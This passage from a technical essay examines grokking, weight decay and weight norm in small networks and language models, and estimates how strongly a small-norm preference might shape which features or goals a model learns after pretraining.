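| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The last column is nearly constant, which fits Notsawo and colleagues' formula. The networks with a decay of 0.00001 may have failed to generalise only because they ran out of time, since they would have needed more than two million steps if the pattern continued. Manir and Rupa say instead that too little decay prevents generalisation. The networks with a decay of 0.002 failed because they never fitted the training data. Transformers trained with AdamW followed no such simple rule. Their mean delay was 35,333 steps at a decay of 0.5, 65,333 at 2 and 24,000 at 5, with large differences between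 runs.

Manir and Rupa also attribute one failure to depth. Four-layer networks without shortcut connections failed in all five runs, while two-layer networks and eight-layer networks with shortcuts often succeeded. But four-layer networks of the same kind generalised in all five runs of a later experiment, which used wider layers, a higher learning rate and weaker decay. The first failure may therefore be due more to the training settings than to depth.

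Manir and Rupa then recorded the norm in six runs. In the five networks of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at the moment of generalisation averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. They infer that each size of model has a threshold norm, and that the other choices only affect how fast training reaches it. In their main example, a ReLU network and a GELU network (GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU) generalised at nearly the same norm. The ReLU network took 6.9 times as long, but the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At equal decay, the delays were 180,000 and 54,000 steps, a ratio of 3.3.

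The threshold also changed with the weight decay. One transformer generalised at 0.0254 with a decay of 1, and another at 0.0160 with a decay of 5. Manir and Rupa ran each configuration only once and did not change the norm directly, so the experiment cannot show whether the norm determined when the transformers generalised.

### The size of updates relative to the weights

Weight decay might speed up grokking without the norm itself mattering. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point to the size of the updates relative to the weights. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by about 0.6 degrees if the vector has length 10, and by about 5.7 degrees if it has length 1.

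If multiplying all of a network's weights by a positive constant leaves its outputs unchanged, the outputs depend only on the direction of the weights. With Adam, the speed of learning then depends on the learning rate divided by the norm, which Lyle and colleagues call the effective learning rate. Weight decay increases this rate by shrinking the norm, and raising the learning rate directly should work just as well.

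They tested this on a transformer modelled on Varma and colleagues', using 20% of the addition table modulo 117 and a million training steps. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one set of runs the norm could vary freely, and in the other they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do as well. When the norm was free, the learning rate had a larger effect than weight decay.

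The norm therefore does not have to fall below its starting value. But memorising usually raises the norm, so the rescaling kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. The experiment changed both the norm and the relative size of the updates, and either could explain why the rescaled networks generalised sooner.

When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which brings the signals between layers to a standard size, the result reversed and the rescaled networks failed completely. They explain that the normalisation made the inputs to attention very large, so each token attended to too few others and attention became hard to train. A network with a free norm can correct this by shrinking its query and key matrices, but a rescaled network cannot. Once Lyle and colleagues applied decay to the normalisation layers' own scale parameters, the rescaled networks generalised. The size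 of some weights therefore mattered, even though the total norm did not need to fall.

With this repaired version, they could also choose when grokking happened. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for generalisation, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

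### Holding the norm at different values

Truong and colleagues varied the norm and the learning rate separately. They trained a small feedforward network to add modulo 59 on 40% of the pairs. Without intervention, its norm rose during memorisation, then fell under weight decay, and the network began to generalise at a norm of about 54.6. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but from a fixed point in training after memorisation, they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

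| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold. It is the norm that the network happens to have reached by the time it generalises in ordinary training. Truong and colleagues describe the delay as exponential. If ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, then

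time to generalise ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, so each extra 10% roughly doubles the time. Above that range the time grows more slowly than the formula predicts. At a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, no network generalised before step 20,000, and Truong and colleagues had themselves once taken this for prevention.

Rescaling at every step also cancels weight decay almost completely, because decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same fraction and the rescaling restores them. After the initial jump to the chosen norm, these networks generalised with a constant norm and practically no decay. This is stronger evidence that the norm need not fall than the distillation result, because these networks were trained without a teacher network.

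The table also counts against relative update size as the full explanation of timing. A network held at a norm of 71.0 with a learning rate of 0.008 took 11 times as long to generalise as one held at 46.4 with a learning rate of 0.001, even though its effective learning rate was 5.2 times as high.

However, the norm in this network also sets the size of the output scores, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Results on transformers suggest that the scores matter. Without layer normalisation, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times its usual value increased the median time from 718 steps to 73,966. With layer normalisation, which stops most weights from setting the scale of the outputs, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most roughly doubled the delay. Truong and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to networks in which the weight norm sets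 the scale of the outputs. This limit matters for language models because normalisation makes their outputs insensitive to the scale of many weights.

This fits the lazy-training explanation, in which larger outputs slow feature learning. Researchers could test it by multiplying the outputs by a constant while holding the weight norm fixed. If the delay in generalization followed the scale of the outputs, changing the norm would be only one way to change the delay.

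Truong and colleagues found similar exponents, from 7.1 to 7.9, for four moduli between 41 and 71, but say that this range is too small to rule out a slow drift. With modulus 31, a network held at 0.85 times its usual norm did not generalise within the time allowed, so a norm can also be too low. A single rescaling had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual course. They also concede that the speed-up at norms below the usual one looks no different from the effect of stronger weight decay.

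They make a stronger claim about the delay above it, that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow states with norms between 63 and 71. But their comparison covered only decay values from 1 to 8. Elsewhere they report that freely trained networks with a decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, so weak decay may reach some of these states. They also found that holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay when the task was to compute the parity of a few bits chosen from many.

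Factors other than the norm also affect when a network generalises. Truong and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues in which a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm. The claim about timing therefore holds best for small networks trained without normalisation on modular addition, where a sustained change in norm has a large effect.

### Does the cheaper solution win?

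Singh and colleagues also present their rising norms as evidence against Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency theory. But that theory is about the norms that two circuits need to produce the same score, and a network's total norm can rise simply because its scores do. Suppose a network's scores grow with the cube of its weights, as in a three-layer ReLU network without biases. It first memorises with a norm of 10 and a smallest margin of 5, and later generalises with a norm of 15 and a smallest margin of 40. Scaled to a margin of 1, the norm falls from about 5.8 to 4.4, so the later solution is more efficient even though its total norm is higher. Singh and colleagues report only the total norm, which is not enough to tell which solution is more efficient.

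Varma and colleagues can also reply that gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient circuits, so their theory does not need weight decay. Lyu and Li's theorem gives one reason to expect this, since under its conditions the margin relative to the norm keeps increasing while the norm grows. Truong and colleagues' networks suggest another reason, which is that when the norm is fixed, a more efficient solution has larger margins and usually a lower loss, so the gradient of the loss favours it without any decay. This bias need not be towards a small L2 norm, because Adam's built-in bias concerns a different norm.

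Lyle and colleagues read Varma and colleagues as reversing the usual order of cause and effect. On this reading, training first finds an efficient circuit, and weight decay can then shrink the norm without harming accuracy. Nanda and colleagues' measurements partly support this, because the general algorithm began to form well before the norm fell sharply. But the norm was also falling slowly during that earlier phase, so the order of events does not show which caused the other.

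Relative update size does not explain which solution a network reaches. Large updates can move a network out of a memorising solution, but Lyle and colleagues point out that they can also move it to another one that generalises badly. Large updates also would not explain ungrokking, in which a network returns to memorisation when trained on a smaller training set. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking from the norms of the two circuits.

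The claim that weight norm determines which solution a network learns therefore holds up best for small networks trained on modular arithmetic with L2 weight decay, and even there only if training can reach the solution with the smaller norm. Training with an L1 or nuclear-norm penalty favours whichever solution makes that penalty small, and distillation can favour the general rule directly.

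## Is weight decay in language-model training strong enough to choose between solutions?

The networks that grok are small, and researchers usually train them with strong weight decay, repeatedly using the same few thousand examples. They train language models with weaker decay, mostly on text that is used only once. Decay can select between solutions in a language model only if training lasts long enough for it to shrink the weights that one solution depends on, and if shrinking those weights changes what the model computes.

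### How much of an unused weight remains

Suppose a weight receives no gradient. Each step of AdamW then multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so after n steps the share left is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, or about e^(−ηλn). The weight falls by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the decay timescale. In practice the learning rate rises briefly at the start of training and then falls, so the general formula multiplies the factors for all the steps:

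share left = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₃λ)… ≈ exp(−Σηλ).

Bergsma and colleagues use this product in *Straight to Zero* to calculate how much a language model's random starting weights contribute to its final ones. To a good approximation, this contribution depends only on the average learning rate and the number of steps. The table applies the formula to three illustrative runs.

| Run | Mean learning rate | λ | Steps | Decay timescale | Σηλ | Share left |
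|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | 10⁻³ | 1 | 40,000 | 1,000 steps | 40 | e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Pretraining | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 500,000 | 67,000 steps | 7.5 | e⁻⁷·⁵, or 0.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 steps | 0.002 | 99.8% |

Nanda and colleagues' network needed about ten timescales to generalise. The pretraining run lasts 7.5 timescales, which is of the same order, but the fine-tuning run lasts only 1/500 of a timescale.

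Real settings vary widely around these figures. Even at the usual λ of 0.1, Σηλ depends just as much on the learning rate and the number of steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) describes a 610-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, its Σηλ is about 4.9. The largest run reported in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) also used λ = 0.1, on a model with about 930 million parameters, but its higher learning rate and roughly 374,000 steps give a Σηλ of about 99, more than in the grokking example. Both are research models much smaller than today's leading systems, and the leading closed developers do not publish their settings.

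A large Σηλ means only that decay has time to remove weights that gradients don't maintain. If shrinking a weight would raise the loss, gradients counteract the decay. AdamW holds a weight w steady when its average gradient, divided by the gradient's typical size, equals λ|w| in magnitude. For a weight of 0.03 and λ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.003, so gradients can preserve the weight even if their consistent part is only 0.3% of their typical size and the rest is batch-to-batch noise. With λ = 1, the figure is 3%. At ordinary settings, decay can therefore decide between two solutions only when their losses are nearly equal.

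### Weights whose overall size does not matter

Most language models contain normalisation layers. When one directly follows a weight matrix W, doubling W doubles the signal, but the layer undoes the doubling, so the output stays the same. Weight decay can therefore shrink such a scale-invariant matrix a thousandfold without limiting the functions the network can compute.

Decay does still raise such a matrix's effective learning rate, the effect that Lyle and colleagues studied, and a short calculation shows where that rate settles. Since changing the length of W has no effect on the loss, the gradient has no component along W. Each update, of length η‖u‖, is therefore at right angles to W and makes it longer, by Pythagoras, while decay makes it shorter. To a first approximation,

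new ‖W‖² = ‖W‖² − 2ηλ‖W‖² + η²‖u‖².

The length stops changing when the last two terms cancel, which happens at

‖W‖ = ‖u‖ × √(η/(2λ)).

At that point each update has a length of √(2ηλ) relative to the matrix. With η = 0.00015 and λ = 0.1, every step turns W by about 0.3 degrees. Raising λ to 0.4 halves the norm and doubles the angle to 0.6 degrees. (The calculation treats Adam's updates as if they were also at right angles to W and unrelated to one another, which is only roughly true.)

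Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, observed this balance in small language models trained at a constant learning rate. The singular values of the weight matrices scaled together in proportion to √(η/λ), and the shape of their distribution hardly changed. If decay were simplifying these matrices, we would expect the small singular values to shrink faster than the large ones. Kobayashi and colleagues found that decay lowered the rank of products of attention matrices, but the spectra that Fan and colleagues show are for feed-forward matrices, where the argument about products does not directly apply.

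For a scale-invariant matrix, a schedule of learning rates can replace weight decay entirely. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) credits this result to Li and Arora, who proved it for SGD with momentum. The case without momentum is simple. Halving a scale-invariant matrix doubles its gradient, so a step at the same learning rate turns it four times as far. Shrinking the matrix by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step therefore has the same effect on its direction as not shrinking it and dividing the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)² at each step. The two runs compute the same function throughout, although the norm stays moderate in the run with decay and grows without limit in the other, so the norm of such a matrix cannot measure the simplicity of what it computes. *Rotational Equilibrium* also cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hoffer and colleagues, who found that decay's apparent regularising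 effect came mainly from the higher effective learning rate.

Few matrices in a transformer are exactly scale-invariant. The clearest examples are the query and key matrices in models that normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Elsewhere, normalisation usually comes before a block of layers, and the block adds its output to a running total. Doubling one block's output matrix makes its contribution larger relative to the others. The final result stays the same only if everything added to the total doubles, including the initial embeddings. Decay shrinks all the decayed matrices at the same rate, so much of its effect is on their common scale, but the relative sizes of the blocks' contributions can still matter.

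Several kinds of parameter are not scale-invariant at all:

- the final layer, which sets the size of the output scores
- the gains inside normalisation layers, which multiply the signal after it has been brought to a standard size
- biases, if the model has any
- query and key matrices without normalisation after them, whose size determines how sharply attention focuses on a few tokens
- embeddings, whose size sets how much the original token counts against what later blocks add.

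Decay could limit the function through these parameters, but developers often exempt some of them. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) apply no decay to embeddings, normalisation layers or biases. Fan and colleagues exempt embeddings and gains. An undecayed gain can also cancel the effect of decay on the matrix after it, because doubling the gain and halving the matrix leaves the function unchanged.

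*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports an experiment on a network with two scale-invariant layers and an output layer that was not scale-invariant, trained at four strengths of weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1. The norms of the scale-invariant layers fell much further than that of the output layer, as expected if shrinking the weights raises the loss only where their size affects the network's output. A fall in a model's total norm may therefore come mostly from layers whose norm does not affect the function.

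Decay can still remove part of a scale-invariant matrix. If half of the matrix receives useful updates and the other half receives none, the matrix's total length settles at a constant while the idle half shrinks by a factor of e every decay timescale. This changes the function, because the idle half contributes a smaller share of the signal. In a large model, however, almost no weights are completely idle. Under Adam, even weights with tiny gradients take steps of nearly normal length, mostly in random directions, so an unused circuit is more likely to be overwritten by noise than to shrink to zero.

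### What decay does in pretraining

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared weight decay strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 in models with 124 million parameters. With AdamW, 0.5 gave the lowest loss on held-out text at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens, where 0.1 was better. Training without decay was clearly worse, and for most optimizers the gap grew with longer runs. The basic version of Muon, which decays only the embeddings, the final layer and a few other parameters, did much worse than a version that decays all parameters.

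Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay strengths below 0.1 made little difference to the pretraining loss of their Llama-2 models. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, whereas Semenov and colleagues' longest runs used about 135. Since omitting decay did more harm in longer runs, the two results may be compatible.

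These comparisons show that decay helps, but they don't show that it helps by selecting solutions with a small norm. Semenov and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed the decay strength λ, so stronger decay also made the updates larger relative to the weights.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give a different account of why the best strength depends on the length of training. One can write AdamW's weights as a weighted average of past updates, in which the decay timescale determines how far back the average reaches. A short timescale discards updates from early in training, when the model was poor. A long one averages over more updates and so cancels more of the noise in the gradients. (This is a simplification, since each update depends on the weights at the time.) Bergsma and colleagues express the timescale as a fraction of the whole run,

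τ = batch size / (η × λ × number of training tokens),

with η at its peak value. After fitting hundreds of models, they found that the best τ is about 1 at one token per parameter and falls roughly with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Changing the batch size hardly affected the best τ, so λ should rise in proportion to the batch size.

The learning rate in these runs averages half its peak, so Σηλ equals 1/(2τ). At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted curve gives τ of about 0.21 and Σηλ of about 2.4, so an idle weight would end training at 9% of its initial size. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, τ is about 0.03 and Σηλ about 18. (The paper's text gives a rounder figure of 0.01 for τ, which would make Σηλ 50.) The best λ for a given model falls as the dataset grows, but more slowly than the number of steps rises, so total decay increases. Models trained for a long time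 therefore undergo enough decay to erase almost anything in the weights that the training data do not keep reinforcing.

Tuning the weight-decay strength λ lowers the loss only slightly, though. In a 610-million-parameter model trained with small batches of 63 sequences, tuning λ instead of leaving it at 0.1 lowered the loss from 2.595 to 2.579. At the best batch size, tuning made no difference. A wide range of strengths leads to nearly the same loss, although the models may differ in ways that the loss does not measure.

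Han and colleagues pretrained language models at several strengths of weight decay, fine-tuned them on other tasks, and found that the strength with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best for later performance. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had seen 140 tokens per parameter, λ = 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3, but the model pretrained at 0.3 did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was lowest at 0.6, while later performance was best at 1.0. Stronger decay also made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier. These results are good evidence that decay affects which of several similarly accurate models training reaches. They do not show that the chosen model computes a simpler function, and a higher effective learning rate might produce the same differences.

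### Changing the decay during training

Two papers from 2026 report gains from weakening weight decay as training proceeds. This would be surprising if the benefit of decay came from a small norm, because then shrinking the weights steadily over the whole run should work well.

Apte multiplies λ by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. With ordinary decay, a matrix's norm settles at a level that depends on η/λ, so the norm falls with the learning rate. With the scaled version, η/λ stays constant and the norm stays roughly constant. In the run with about 930 million parameters, the scaled version reached the ordinary run's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, so the larger norm went with faster learning. But the scaled version still applies a lot of decay. If the learning rate follows the usual cosine curve, Σηλ over 374,000 steps is about 73, compared with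 about 99 for ordinary decay. The experiment is therefore evidence against pushing the norm down late in training, but not against weight decay in general.

Ferbach and colleagues make λ fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Leaving aside the learning-rate schedule, a weight that receives no gradient updates then shrinks in proportion to 1/t^ω, with ω constant, rather than exponentially. It loses the same fraction between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They argue that this suits language because the information in text is spread over ever longer stretches of training, so a fixed timescale eventually becomes too short. For some optimizers, this schedule improved efficiency by about 10% over constant decay. Their explanation, like the one in *Power Lines*, concerns how long the weights retain past updates and does not involve a preference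 for small norm.

### Strong decay when data are scarce

The results look more like classical regularisation when a model sees the same text many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) restricted training to 200 million tokens. With a weight decay of λ = 0.1, adding passes over the data or adding parameters eventually raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

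| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The largest model had a decay timescale of about 310 steps at the peak learning rate, shorter than in Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiment.

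Other groups find the same pattern. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the harm from repeated data with a single overfitting coefficient, which a weight decay of 1.0 reduced by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds that more repetition requires stronger decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. It reports that small models need the increase most, while the best λ in Kim and colleagues' table rises with model size. But Kim and colleagues gave every model the same 200 million tokens, so their larger models had far less data per parameter, whereas the *Bridging* paper compares models at the same number of tokens per parameter.

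In these experiments a model can lower its training loss either by storing passages or by learning patterns that carry over to new text, and strong decay makes it rely more on the patterns. Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits would predict this, although none of these studies measured the circuits' norms. The best decay strength also depends on how people will use the model. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, and got the best results when they trained each one with weaker decay and more passes over the data. Each model overfit more, but averaging helped to offset this.

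This case may become more important in practice. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. If developers respond by repeating data, they may also adopt the strong weight decay that helps when data is repeated.

### What is left to choose after one pass

When a model sees each passage only once, memorising a passage, even word for word, does not lower the loss on later batches, which contain different text. The loss on each fresh batch estimates the loss on new text in general, so minimising it already favours general solutions, and weight decay need not choose between two solutions that fit equally well. In modular addition, by contrast, the lookup table and the general algorithm both reach almost zero training loss. Apte reasons similarly that overfitting is unlikely when the amount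 of data far exceeds the number of weights.

The argument has limits, because real text contains duplicates, and even a passage seen once leaves a trace. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measured these traces by running finished models on their training data in the original order. Loss was lower on passages from some stretches of training than on others, and loss on passages from early in training was about the same as on unseen text. Lengthening the decay timescale moved the stretch with the lowest loss earlier.

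In one set of models with 610 million parameters, however, the advantage on training text, summed over the whole run, stayed about the same as the timescale changed. Decay seems to have had more effect on which passages the models memorised than on how much they memorised. More tokens per parameter did reduce the advantage, which suggests that more data limits memorisation more reliably than stronger decay does. Bergsma and colleagues speculate that some learning-rate schedules lead models to rely more on general structure and others on memorisation, but they did not look inside the models to check.

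Even with plenty of training text, two general rules can make the same predictions on all of it and still differ in situations it never covers. No amount of data from the same source will separate them, so the loss is the same for both, and weak but persistent decay could matter. For decay to favour one rule because of its norm, the rules must differ in the weights they need, and the difference must lie in weights whose size affects the output. Training must also be able to move from one rule to the other without passing through much worse predictions. The pretraining studies test none of these conditions, since they measure loss, rank or performance on later tasks.

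### Reinforcement learning and adapters

After pretraining, developers train models further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely. Much of the concern about models' goals is about this stage, because it rewards models for what their actions achieve. Weight decay also has the least time to shrink the weights during this stage.

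For example, a reinforcement-learning run might have a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a λ of 0.1 and 5,000 steps. Its Σηλ is 0.0005, so decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by 0.05%. A weight of 0.03 would lose 0.000015, while Adam's gradient steps could move it by up to about 0.005, more than 300 times as far. At each step, decay is as strong relative to the gradient step as in pretraining with the same λ, but the run is too short for its effect to build up. Ten decay timescales would take 100 million steps. If post-training data fit two goals equally well, weight decay during such a run would do almost nothing to favor the one with the smaller weight norm.

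Even pretraining text has little effect when training takes only a few steps at a very low learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Its developers added mathematics problems during the final 40 million tokens of training and found no benefit on a test of similar problems. With batches of 16 million tokens, that phase lasted about three steps, at a learning rate below 10⁻⁶.

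Low-rank adaptation, the best-known adapter method, leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. Decay acts only on A and B, so it pulls the model towards its pretrained state rather than towards zero weights. Because the change is a product of two factors, decay penalises its nuclear norm, as it does for attention products. Adapters also tend to train at higher learning rates. With η = 0.0002, λ = 0.1 and 2,000 steps, Σηλ is 0.04, so without gradients the factors would lose about 4% and their product about 8%. This pull is stronger than in the fine-tuning example, but still far less than one timescale. Any effect it has favours a small change to the pretrained model, whatever that model's norm.

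Weight decay during pretraining can still influence this stage indirectly. One of Han and colleagues' fine-tuning tasks was on safety, and a separate model scored how harmful the answers were. Models pretrained with more decay than usual adapted better on this task too. Strong decay in pretraining may therefore change what a model can easily learn later, even if decay during the later training does almost nothing.

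### Small norm without weight decay

One could object that this arithmetic is irrelevant, because gradient training favours a small norm relative to the margin even without weight decay. Semenov and colleagues' measurements do not refute this. The norms of their models grew during training, and grew more with weaker decay, but this growth does not show how large the norms were relative to the margin.

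The reply is weak for language models, however, because text does not meet the margin theorems' condition of separability and Adam's own tendency concerns a different norm. If the built-in tendency had the same effect as decay, removing decay should have done little harm to performance, but in Semenov and colleagues' longer runs it did considerable harm. That may be because decay raises the effective learning rate, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about norms either way.

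The starting point matters more in post-training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from pretrained weights and take small steps. If they resemble linear regression, where gradient descent stops at the solution nearest its start, they favour solutions that require little change to the pretrained model.

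## What does a goal cost in norm when the model already has the features it needs?

If training after pretraining favours small changes to the model, the relevant quantity is the extra norm needed to make behaviour depend on a goal, given the features the model already has. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and that later layers can use. For example, a model may already represent whether a user seems satisfied and whether an answer would get a high mark. Making it aim for satisfied users or high marks then mostly requires connecting an existing feature to the output.

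### Reading a feature or building one

Suppose a feature has activation s when it is present, and the model must use it to add c to the score of some action. A weight w on the feature adds ws, so w has to be c/s. This adds

c²/s²

to the squared norm. (All costs here are in squared norm, because the squares of separate weights simply add up.) The alternative is to build a new feature with one ReLU unit that reads an input of length 1. Its incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to c, so by the earlier identity for a single hidden unit they add at least 2c. Reading the existing feature is cheaper when c²/s² is less than 2c, or

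c < 2s².

The values in the table are for c = 4. The bit counts use Lan and colleagues' code for fractions, plus 16 bits to specify one of 65,536 features or inputs.

| Way of producing a score of 4 | New weights | Added squared norm | Added bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a strong feature (s = 2) | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| Read a weak feature (s = 0.5) | 8 | 64 | 29 |
| Build a new feature | 2 and 2 | 8 | 34 |

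Using the weak feature takes 16 times as much norm as using the strong one, but only four more bits. Description length includes the bits needed to name the feature, and the name is equally long whether the feature is strong or weak. A code could give shorter names to features that the network uses often, but name length would then depend on frequency of use, not on activation strength.

The 8 for a new feature is a minimum. A single unit cannot compute from raw text whether an answer would get a high mark, so building that feature from nothing would take far more. The model can avoid the 64 for the weak feature by passing that feature through one extra unit that amplifies it. The two new weights then have to multiply to 8, and they add only 16.

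Redundancy also lowers the norm while lengthening a list of connections, as in the earlier example of four equal inputs. A feature is usually spread over many units, and s is then the length of the whole activation vector. Sixteen copies of the weak feature have a combined length of 2, so reading all of them takes a squared norm of 4, the same as reading the strong feature. Overlap between features raises the norm. If the strong feature lies at 30 degrees to another feature that must not affect the behaviour, the model can use only the part of the strong feature at right angles to the other one. That part has length 1, so the squared norm needed rises from 4 to 16.

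Several features often fit the training data equally well. If the strong and the weak feature are both present in every training example, the smallest-norm weights that give a score of 4 use both. Each feature's contribution to the score is proportional to the square of its activation, so the strong feature supplies 94% and the weak one 6%. The shortest description uses only one of them. A preference for small norm could therefore leave a model with a mixture of correlated goals, dominated by the one with the strongest features.

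The calculation assumes the existing weights stay fixed, but training could also strengthen a weak feature by changing the weights that produce it. Normalisation layers also complicate the calculation, because they make a feature's size relative to other features matter more than its absolute size.

### What a condition adds

A goal may apply only in some situation Z. To act on it only then, the model needs a unit that responds when the goal's feature and the feature for Z are both present. It can read both features and set its threshold so that either one alone leaves it at zero. If their activations are s and z, the smallest squared norm for a score of c is

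2c × √(1/s² + 1/z²),

leaving out the threshold. With c = 4 and s = 2, this is 5.7 if the feature for Z is strong (z = 2) and 16.5 if it is weak (z = 0.5), compared with 4 for the goal without a condition. In description length, the condition adds at least the 16 bits that name Z, plus a few for the extra weight and the threshold, and Z's strength makes little difference.

If every training example comes from situation Z, leaving out the condition saves both norm and bits without affecting the fit. Both measures therefore predict that behaviour learned in a narrow setting will often spread to other settings. The exception is a model that already has a strong feature for the narrow case and only a weak one for the general case. The narrow rule then needs less norm (4 against 64 or 16 with the figures above), while the two rules take almost the same number of bits.

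### Shortcuts and their exceptions

A similar choice arises in image classifiers. Many learn shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, where hair colour was correlated with gender. They gave rare combinations, such as blond men, extra weight in the loss. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the combination it classified least accurately. The larger networks that fitted every training example had errors above 60% on that combination, although their average error was lower.

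To explain this, they analyse a linear classifier with a shortcut, a noisier "core" feature that reflects the true label, and many random inputs that let the classifier memorise individual examples. They prove that if the classifier uses the shortcut, the squared norm it needs grows only with the number of exceptions to the shortcut. If it uses the core feature, the squared norm it needs grows with the whole training set, because noise makes that feature misleading for a fixed share of the examples.

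Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 of which are exceptions to the shortcut, and that raising one example's margin by 1 through memorisation takes one unit of squared norm. A weight of 1 on the shortcut gives 950 examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Raising each exception's margin by 2 then takes 4 units, or 200 in total. If the noise in the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 1 on that feature leaves about half the examples with a margin below 1, and making up the shortfalls takes about 500 units.

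Description length gives the same result here. It takes about 280 bits to specify which 50 of 1,000 examples are exceptions, and about 630 bits to specify the roughly 160 examples that the core feature gets wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues also report that a stronger L2 penalty reduced the worst-group error of large networks. This is consistent with their explanation, which concerns the smallest norm among solutions that fit every example. A strong penalty probably stops the network from memorising the exceptions, because that would require too large a norm. Relying on the shortcut would then produce a high loss, because the rare groups are given extra weight. More weight decay can thus have the opposite effect to a slight preference for small norm.

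### When the true feature is perfect

The two measures disagree if the true feature predicts every label. Description length then favours the true feature because it leaves no exceptions to list. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers still use shortcuts in such cases.

In the simplest case, the only inputs are a perfect feature with values ±1 and a shortcut with values ±B that is wrong on some examples. Any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin on those exceptions, and only a larger weight on the perfect feature can restore it. The largest-margin solution, which is also the minimum-norm classifier, therefore ignores the shortcut, however large B is. A norm-minimising learner relies on a strong feature only if fitting its exceptions takes little extra norm.

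With real images it often is. Nagarajan and colleagues find that the norm needed to fit images of handwritten digits grows with the number of images, so fitting only the exceptions takes much less than fitting everything. Let r be the ratio of these two norms, both measured without the shortcut. For a shortcut with values ±1, they prove that the largest-margin classifier gives it a weight of at least

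1 − 2√r.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. As the shortcut becomes less reliable, exceptions become more common, r approaches 1, and a separate upper bound brings the weight down to zero.

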